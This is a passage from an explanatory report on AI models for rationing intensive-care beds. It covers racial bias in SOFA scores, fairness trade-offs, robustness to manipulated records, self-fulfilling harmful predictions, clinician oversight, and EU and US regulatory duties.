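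*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021), however, found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that this study compared how many patients of each race fell into each priority group, but not their survival within the groups. This is a good objection, since the racial groups in Miller's study had nearly identical SOFA distributions and still died at different rates.

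Results for COVID-19 patients show the same pattern as the larger studies. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients in a Connecticut health system were more likely than White patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths.

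### Unequal priority from a score with no detected bias

A score can predict equally well for everyone and still give one group lower priority, if that group arrives sicker. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues studied 498 ICU patients at six Boston-area hospitals in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (2022). Staff had scored the patients in spring 2020 to prepare for a shortage, which did not occur. The score combined SOFA with other illnesses or life expectancy. It put 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%).

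The AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients, and tests found no significant miscalibration in either group. But 72% of Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. The study is also small. With one fewer Black patient in the lowest group, the main difference would not have been statistically significant, and a test on 79 people would detect only a large calibration error.

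The researchers also simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had needed a ventilator, assuming that anyone refused one would die. If only the highest-priority group got ventilators, 18 of the 41 Black patients (44%) would have died when in reality they survived, compared with 58 of the 203 others (29%). A lottery for the same number of ventilators would have raised the additional deaths from 76 to 88 and did not consistently help any racial group. In a milder shortage, with 30 patients going without, the lottery caused 23 additional deaths and the score caused 8.

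Recalibration can't remove this kind of inequality, because the predictions may already be accurate. Riviello and colleagues suggest adding a correction for the effects of racism to the severity score. Someone who wants only to save the most lives would reject it, but someone who thinks past discrimination made these patients sicker may see it as the minimum that fairness requires.

### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

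When two groups have different death rates, a model that is equally calibrated for both generally cannot also have the same recall and the same rate of false alarms in both. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 50%, flags those at 50%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% (flagged) | 100 | 200 |
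| Deaths among them | 50 | 100 |
| Patients at 5% (not flagged) | 900 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 45 | 40 |
| Death rate | 9.5% | 14% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 53% | 71% |
| Share of survivors wrongly flagged | 5.5% | 11.6% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, a 50% risk of death. Yet the model misses nearly half the deaths in group A, and it wrongly flags survivors in group B about twice as often. The numbers are linked by a formula in which *d* is the group's death rate:

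share of survivors wrongly flagged = recall × *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − precision)/precision

If a model has the same recall and precision in two groups with different death rates, it must wrongly flag a different share of survivors in each group, unless it never raises a false alarm or never catches a death. Requiring calibration instead of equal precision is slightly less restrictive, because the flagged patients in one group could have a higher average risk than those in the other. But a flag would then indicate a different risk of death in each group.

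The hospital could lower recall in group B to 53% by removing the flag from 53 of that group's 200 flagged patients. Those 53 have the same 50% risk as the patients it flags in group A, and the hospital would still wrongly flag 8.6% of group B's survivors.

A rule that ranks patients by their chance of survival needs to be calibrated within each group to compare those chances correctly. In a warning system, a large gap in recall matters more. Any good survival model will have such a gap between age groups, because older patients die more often and a single threshold usually catches a larger share of their deaths than of younger patients' deaths.

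### Whether some groups are easier to misclassify under attack

The WiDS attack results are totals for all the patients who died, so they don't show whether the search succeeds more often for women, younger patients or Black patients. Differences by age seem likely. Suppose a model predicts death when *z* is above zero, and two patients' measurements each add 0.3 to *z*. Age adds 0.8 for an 80-year-old and nothing for a 40-year-old. An attack that can lower *z* by 0.5 through the measurements, but can't change age, leaves the older patient at 0.6 and moves the younger one to −0.2, so only the younger patient's prediction changes from death to survival.

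Adversarial training could widen such gaps because it reduces the average loss over all patients, and that average can improve while a small group becomes easier to misclassify. Checking for this requires about 370 deaths in each group to measure a robust accuracy of 60% to within five points. If a group accounts for 15% of deaths, the dataset needs about 2,500 deaths in all, or some 27,000 patients at 9% mortality.

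In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees and random forests to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy volunteers, using data on 1,084 participants, and compared results by race, age and sex. One of their attacks reversed 5% of the training labels, and the other added a column that matched the participant's group 90% of the time. Neither attack searched for small changes to a patient's record.

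The results are also hard to interpret because the article's text and a table caption disagree. In the analysis by race, the text attributes a fall in the decision tree's accuracy from 81.5% to 71.1% to the reversed labels. According to the caption, those two figures compare the model without and with a step meant to reduce bias. The same step lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 74.6% when there was no attack. If the caption is right, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.6 points without the step and 3.5 points with it, not by the ten points claimed in the text.

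Other figures in the article can't be right as labelled. It reports that a decision tree with 82% accuracy had a recall of 5% and correctly identified 3% of healthy people, but accuracy always lies between those two rates. The article also reports a loss of fairness where the gap between racial groups shrank from 0.46 to 0.105.

In the study's neural network, adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap in positive predictions between racial groups from 9.4 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9%. This method usually trains a model against a second network that predicts each person's group from the model's predictions. It doesn't train the model on altered records, so the study doesn't show whether attacks on patient records, or training against them, affect groups differently, even for Parkinson's disease. Hospitals should treat the question as open for ICU survival models and test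 their own.

### How a harmful model can become more accurate

Every test so far compares predictions with recorded outcomes, but once a hospital acts on the predictions, they help determine those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) begins with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. The centre reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. As a result, the model separates the two groups better than before.

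The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after it begins to guide treatment, and harmful if outcomes get worse for some group of patients. A model can be both. Suppose two ICUs each treat 1,000 patients, half with low lactate and half with high. With full treatment, 10% of the low-lactate patients and 40% of the high-lactate patients would die, and the model predicts exactly these risks. One ICU withdraws intensive treatment from everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and 80% of its high-lactate patients then die. The other uses the same threshold to call in a specialist team, which cuts the death rate among its high-lactate patients to 15%.

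| | Before the model | Treatment withdrawn | Specialist team called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, low lactate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths, high lactate | 200 | 400 | 75 |
| Precision | 40% | 80% | 15% |
| Recall | 80% | 89% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

All three measures improve when withdrawing treatment kills 200 more patients, and worsen when calling the team saves 125. A hospital that monitored only these measures would therefore keep the harmful use and abandon the helpful one.

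van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. It then starts to treat only those with the better predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient, AUC can't fall, because treatment widens the gap in outcomes between them or withdrawal does. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC in earlier validation offers no protection. In the researchers' simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC under some ordinary treatment effects.

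A rising AUC can be a good sign. If the hospital had treated nobody before and then started to treat likely survivors, the rise would mean that the treatment was helping them. To interpret a change in AUC, one needs to know who received treatment before the hospital adopted the model, who receives it now, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

A calibration check would reveal the harm in the table at first, because the model predicted 200 deaths among the high-lactate patients and 400 occurred. But poor calibration is usually corrected by retraining the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict an 80% risk of death for these patients, which matches the death rate under the new policy and would seem to justify that policy even more strongly.

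van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. In the lactate example, the reason is simple. If the predicted 40% matches the death rate before and after, the death rate hasn't changed, so acting on the model has made no difference. With many features, patients who gained and patients who lost could have the same predicted risk and cancel each other out, so good calibration in both periods wouldn't prove that nobody had been harmed.

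The argument applies less directly to a true shortage. The hospital in the example could have kept treating everyone, but a hospital without enough beds can't, so it has to compare ways of choosing patients. Suppose there are 500 beds for the 1,000 patients, and 15% of low-lactate patients die without one. If the likely survivors get the beds, 50 + 400 = 450 patients die. If the high-lactate patients get them, 75 + 200 = 275 die. Nobody could tell from the AUC of 0.85 under the worse rule that a better one exists.

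### Deaths that follow a decision to stop treatment

Doctors were withdrawing treatment from some patients long before learned models existed, so the training data already contain deaths that partly reflect doctors' expectations. Suppose 100 past patients arrived in a deep coma. Doctors withdrew life support from 60, all of whom died, and 16 of the 40 who stayed on treatment also died. A model trained on these records learns a 76% risk of death.

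The risk with continued treatment could be anything from 16%, if all 60 patients taken off life support would have lived, to 76%, if none would have. If the 60 had the same prospects as the others, it would be 40%. Doctors probably chose the patients with the least hope, so the risk is likely higher than 40%, but we can't tell how much higher from the outcomes alone. If doctors then withdraw life support from 80 of the next 100 patients because of the 76% prediction, and 40% of the remaining 20 die, the recorded death rate rises to 88%, and the next model will learn that figure.

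These decisions can also distort comparisons between groups. In the data used by Miller and colleagues, 9.7% of White patients' stays involved a limit on treatment, such as an order not to resuscitate, compared with 5.6% of Black patients' stays. That might have explained why more White patients died at the same SOFA score, but the racial difference in deaths remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on patients with no limits. This is reassuring, although the second analysis excluded many of the patients whom doctors considered least likely to recover, and doctors may not have judged both groups alike.

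Biased scores and self-fulfilling predictions can also reinforce each other. Suppose a score predicts a 30% risk of death for patients whose true risk with treatment is 20%. If the hospital refuses beds to a quarter of them, and 60% of those refused die, the group's death rate becomes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%, and an audit would find the score perfectly calibrated for this group.

An adversarial test counts a recorded death as the right answer, even if the patient died because doctors stopped treatment. Suppose that, of the 90 patients who died in a test set of 1,000, ten would have survived if doctors had continued treatment. If the model predicts death for all ten and an attack can't change those predictions, they add 11 percentage points to its robust accuracy among patients who died. A model that predicted survival for them would lose those points, even though it would be a better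 guide to whether to continue treatment. Adversarial training then trains the network to keep predicting death for such patients even when their measurements improve a little.

The recorded deaths are still the correct labels for forecasting deaths under usual care. The error comes from using that forecast to decide whether to treat someone.

### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to report results by group. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) presents free software that does this for ICU early-warning models. The software compares recall, precision, calibration and the time between the first correct alarm and the event. It can group patients by sex, race or medical features such as the reason for admission, and it checks whether some groups have more missing measurements. A hospital could add robust accuracy to the same report.

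Such a report still requires a choice between fairness measures. The software can recalculate precision as if every group had the same event rate. In the example with groups A and B, this would leave A's precision at 50% but lower B's to 39%, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear to treat B worse.

The software's significance test draws 100 random resamples of the test patients and compares the two sets of results as if each resample were a new observation. With that many resamples, a gap well within the range of chance can count as significant. A confidence interval for the gap would be safer. If the hospital's own decisions have made a biased prediction come true, even a detailed comparison of predictions with recorded deaths cannot detect the bias.

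Better outcome measures deal with part of that problem. For each death, the hospital can record whether, when and why doctors limited treatment. It can then report the model's results with and without those patients. As in the coma example, it can also calculate the lowest and highest risk that would fit the data. Deleting those patients from the data would bias the results, because the remaining ones had better prospects. Following patients after discharge also helps, since someone who goes home to die may count as a survivor in hospital death counts. Riviello and colleagues had data only on hospital deaths, although the policy they were judging also aimed to save years of life.

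A randomised evaluation tests whether using the model helps. The hospital could show predictions to staff on some randomly chosen wards and hide them on others, then compare death rates instead of AUC. This is easiest to defend for a warning system, because nobody loses a bed. Detecting a fall in mortality from 9% to 8% would take about 12,000 patients in each arm, and more if whole wards are randomised, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Testing whether the effect differs by race or age would take many more. The result would apply only to the version of the model in the trial and the way staff used it there.

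Models of treatment effect estimate two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without it, and rank patients by the difference. In the 500-bed example, intensive treatment lowers the risk by 5 points for a low-lactate patient and by 40 points for a high-lactate one, so ranking by the difference would correctly give the beds to the high-lactate group. But such a model has to learn from similar patients who did and didn't receive the treatment, which rules out WiDS for decisions about ICU admission. In other datasets, any reason for the doctors' choice of treatment that isn't in the record can bias the estimate.

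These models are also harder to test. Each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the difference it makes for that patient. A tester can measure how much a small change to the record alters the estimated benefit, but can't check either estimate against a recorded answer. Testers can check only whether the estimates are right on average, using groups of patients with similar estimates, ideally from a randomised trial.

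## Human oversight and legal duties

A common safeguard against the faults described so far is to have a clinician make the final decision and overrule the model when it is wrong. European and American rules both rely on this to some extent. It works only if clinicians can recognize wrong predictions, and they often have to judge a prediction from the same record that caused the error.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong predictions

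In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how AI advice affects diagnosis by 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short case descriptions of people with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

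On those figures, a hospital would lose more than it gained if more than about 20% (2.9 / 14.2) of its model's advice were as bad as the biased model's.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

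Both experiments used cases on a screen. An intensive care doctor can also examine the patient, which should make some errors easier to spot. But some rationing plans give the decision to a triage officer who isn't treating the patient, so that no doctor has to choose between her own patient and someone else's. That officer may see only the record, in which case she has no independent way to notice if someone has lowered the lactate value in it.

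Overruling the model also creates errors. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, the model makes 114 wrong predictions and 886 right ones. Suppose clinicians overrule 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. They correct 68 errors and introduce 89, so 135 predictions end up wrong instead of 114. If they still overruled 60% of the wrong predictions, they would have to leave more than 92% of the right ones alone to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

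In live use, staff can instead fail to act on good advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen. A program analysed emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests, of which 654 were confirmed. Dispatchers saw the alert for a random half of the flagged calls. They recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of every eight flagged calls were false alarms, which may have taught dispatchers to discount the alerts.

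Emergency department nurses can see the patient, unlike call-centre staff, so a hospital that wants to rely on its nurses or doctors as a safeguard should measure how well they catch wrong predictions. In a training session, it can show them past cases, some with deliberately wrong predictions, and count how many of those they reject. Forty wrong predictions are enough for a rough estimate. If staff reject 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch runs from about 35% to 65%.

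### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. One way a system can fall into that class is by having a use listed in Annex III. Point 5(d), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, covers the dispatch and prioritisation of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

It is unclear whether the EU's high-risk category covers AI used to ration intensive care beds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give software that puts emergency department patients in order of priority, without assessing them clinically, as an example of a high-risk system, and software that estimates healing times for room and bed management as an example of one that is not. A model that ranks patients for the last ICU bed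 seems much closer to the emergency department example, but its developer might describe it as bed-management software.

According to the European Commission, a system's classification depends only on its intended purpose, and a provider can't exempt it simply by requiring human involvement, such as a doctor's. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider might satisfy its wording with a warning about over-reliance and an override button, although neither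 would have shown the clinicians in Jabbour's study which advice was bad. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It specifically requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, so it covers both the backdoor and the adversarial examples discussed earlier.

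Article 15 leaves much of the testing undefined. It sets no perturbation budget, list of constraints or minimum recall under attack. The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify the measure, so a provider could in principle report 91% accuracy for a model that predicts survival for every patient.

The security duty also concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit the system, but a doctor who orders tests selectively or reports a dialysis that never took place is an authorised user. Article 15 separately requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from people's interaction with the system. A regulator might interpret that broadly enough to cover such a doctor, but I wouldn't count on it. The transplant scandal suggests that insiders are the more likely source of false entries, so a hospital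 should test for them whether or not the article requires it.

### Which date applies to a triage model

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are, or form part of, a regulated product such as a medical device.

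An ICU survival model used for individual patients would probably be a medical device, because European device law covers software intended for prediction or prognosis of disease. All devices except those in the lowest-risk class need review by an outside body, which puts them under the later date.

It is unclear which date applies to a triage model that fits both descriptions. Under the European Commission's draft, a triage system that qualifies as a device "shall also be classified as high-risk" under the product route if it meets that route's conditions. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) interprets this to mean that both routes apply at once, which would presumably bring in the December 2027 date. But under the draft, Annex III applies if the product route doesn't, and triage systems that aren't devices fall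 under Annex III. This seems to mean that only one route applies, in which case the date is August 2028.

I find the second reading more natural, but the draft isn't binding, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists a consultation open until 23 July 2026. The position is also uncertain for a hospital that builds a model for its own patients, because device law can exempt it from outside review. Planning for December 2027 is safer in both cases.

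Three other changes in the Omnibus matter here.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It may then limit several of the AI Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15, for products covered by that law. The duties for a triage model that is a medical device could therefore be reduced before they take effect.

The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (The Act has separate rules for systems meant for public authorities, and these may apply to some public hospitals.) A hospital should agree with its supplier in writing on whether retraining on last year's patients counts as a significant design change. The grace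 period gives providers a reason to leave older models unchanged, even though those may be the models that most need repair.

Finally, the Omnibus makes it easier to check for unequal errors. Providers and hospitals may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, isn't enough. They have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. A hospital that uses a high-risk system is allowed but not required to process data this way, so a committee that wants subgroup figures has to ask for them.

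### What American rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some triage models as products, and a civil rights office regulates how hospitals use them.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency applies that exclusion. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. Another is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

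A neural network with 186 inputs would probably fail the second condition and count as a device. A short list of monotonic rules might pass, which would exempt it from FDA review. The exemption is reasonable for a model that doctors can check, but they can check only its reasoning. If the displayed lactate value is wrong, even a fully transparent model will give a wrong risk estimate for reasons that look sound.

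It is less clear how the FDA treats urgent decisions. The 2022 version of the guidance considered automation bias and time pressure in deciding whether software only supports a clinician. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the new version drops both factors, so more software can escape device status. The National Law Review still advises developers to expect device oversight if their software gives time-critical directives or hides its logic. Triage during a shortage is time-critical, so a developer should ask the FDA whether its triage software counts as a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment and that the revision doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence.

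For models that are devices, the most relevant document is a 67-page draft guidance from the FDA, issued in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft's approach as covering the product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The draft recommends reporting performance by subgroup and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider, but it doesn't specify how strong an attack a model should withstand. In a February 2026 copy of the FDA's list of planned guidance, the draft was still waiting to be finalised and was on the second of two priority lists.

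Another guidance document, final since August 2025 according to the National Law Review, covers planned changes to AI-enabled devices. A maker can agree with the agency in advance on how it will update a model. For an ICU model, this plan could require the maker to repeat the adversarial and deterioration tests after each retraining, before any hospital gets the new version.

Device cybersecurity has a firmer legal basis. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA revised its guidance on this law in June 2025. These duties mainly protect the device and its connections, so they would help against an intruder who rewrites laboratory messages, but not against a false value that a staff member enters after logging in with a valid password.

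### The American rule on discrimination

The most specific American duty for hospitals comes from section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, which applies to those that receive federal health funding. A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

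The rule is in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but those provisions concern gender identity and don't include section 92.210 (Federal Register, 2026). The American College of Radiology commented in 2025 that a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions on enforcement less clear.

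The rule also covers non-automated tools, so it applies to a SOFA score calculated on paper as well as to a neural network. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) uses a triage flowchart as its first example. The flowchart may be discriminatory if it screens out disabled people without assessing them individually, or if it does not allow for the extra time some of them need to respond to treatment.

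The letter also proposes a test that resembles an adversarial one, in which staff check whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, sex, age or disability. In practice, staff would change only that field in a record and compare the two risks. This is easy and worth doing, but it would miss SOFA's racial bias, which comes partly from creatinine, because SOFA has no field for race. Read literally, only the general prohibition applies to such a tool, because the duties to identify and mitigate cover only tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic.

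The HHS Office for Civil Rights accepts that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose and may need less mitigation, which gives some support to those who want age restored to triage scores. The office doesn't prescribe particular steps. It judges a hospital's mitigation efforts partly by the hospital's size, its resources and whether it used the tool as the developer intended. Rationing beds with a model built to compare death rates would therefore count against a hospital.

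| Rule | Status | Robustness evidence it calls for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to errors, poisoned data and adversarial inputs | Size of attack, measure, pass mark |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Means to understand, override and stop the system | How many errors overseers must catch |
| FDA decision support guidance | Final, January 2026 | None for software outside the device definition | How urgent triage decisions count |
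| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft in February 2026 | Performance by subgroup, attention to AI-specific threats | Strength of attack, pass mark |
| US device cybersecurity law | In force | A plan for vulnerabilities, a list of components | False entries by authorised staff |
| Section 92.210 | In force | Reasonable efforts against discrimination | What is reasonable, bias through proxies such as creatinine |

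None of these rules would settle whether TabTransformer's 45.9% recall under attack is acceptable. That judgement falls to the hospital.

### A file that an ethics committee could judge

An ethics committee can't rerun the tests, so it needs a file that shows what the developers did and where the model fails. The right-hand column lists reasons to send the file back.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | Send it back if |
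|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, the patients, the rule that turns risk into priority, and the care given to those refused | It says only "decision support" |
| Who could change inputs | The person or device behind each field, and the direction that would benefit them | It considers only outside hackers |
| Constraints | Every rule for a valid record, and a limit for each field in clinical units | It gives only a value of ε |
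| Results | Counts of missed deaths and false alarms before and after attack, plus the noise, missing-value and deterioration tests | It gives only accuracy or AUC |
| Subgroup figures | Calibration and errors by race, sex, age and disability, with intervals | It reports no difference in a group with ten deaths |
| Override and appeal | Who decides, how fast, and with what information | The reviewer sees only the record that the model saw |
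| Monitoring | What the hospital checks, how often, and who receives the result | It relies on AUC alone |
| Withdrawal | Numerical limits, the person who can switch the model off, and the replacement | Nobody outside the project can stop it |

The committee should examine the first row most closely, because a model that is acceptable as a warning system can still be unacceptable for rationing. If the hospital proposes rationing, it must also explain in the file how it will estimate how much each patient would benefit from an ICU bed.

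Overrides need more control in rationing than in a warning system. Overriding a warning takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but a doctor who moves her patient up a queue takes a bed from someone else. She may be right about the patient, but she also has the motive described in the section on who could change a record. I would let any treating doctor request an override, require approval from a second clinician with no patient in the queue, and log the reason and both names. The HHS Office for Civil Rights also suggests that staff should be able to override and report decisions that may be discriminatory. The log should show which groups benefit, because overrides granted too freely to well-connected patients could undo careful work on the model.

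Appeals have to be decided in time to affect the patient's care, which may mean within an hour for someone who needs a ventilator. The reviewer should check the monitor's own readings, the laboratory's copy of the results and the patient, because a second opinion based on the same row of data would repeat any errors in it. She should also look for missing tests that the software has scored as normal, correct the record and run the model again.

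If only families who complain get a review, confident and well-informed families will get most of the reviews. The hospital can avoid this by reviewing every refusal where the patient's risk is within measurement error of the cut-off. Patients and families also need to know that a model played a part in the decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The article doesn't entitle them to a different decision, and it doesn't mention systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

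The hospital should compare a random sample of records with the original measurements, as German auditors did for transplants. If 2% of records contain a false entry, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The hospital should also repeat the adversarial test whenever the model, the software that fills in missing data or an important measuring device changes.

Calibration checks should include only patients who were admitted to intensive care, since the model predicts the risk of death with that care. If it predicts 90 deaths among 1,000 such patients, the actual number would rarely fall below 72 or rise above 108 by chance alone. A result outside that range is a reason to suspend the model until someone finds the cause. For a group that makes up 15% of patients, the model would predict 13 or 14 deaths, and the actual number could easily be seven higher or lower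 by chance. The hospital would have to pool data from several thousand patients before it could call that group's results reassuring.

The hospital should record the limits for withdrawing the model before it goes live, when nobody yet depends on it. Besides poor calibration, good grounds for withdrawal include a falsified record that changed who got a bed, a drill in which staff miss most of the planted errors, and a change in how the hospital measures an input. Rationing should also stop when the shortage ends. In every case the hospital needs a replacement ready, such as a lottery among eligible patients or a decision by two doctors. Otherwise staff will keep using a model they know is faulty because they have nothing else.
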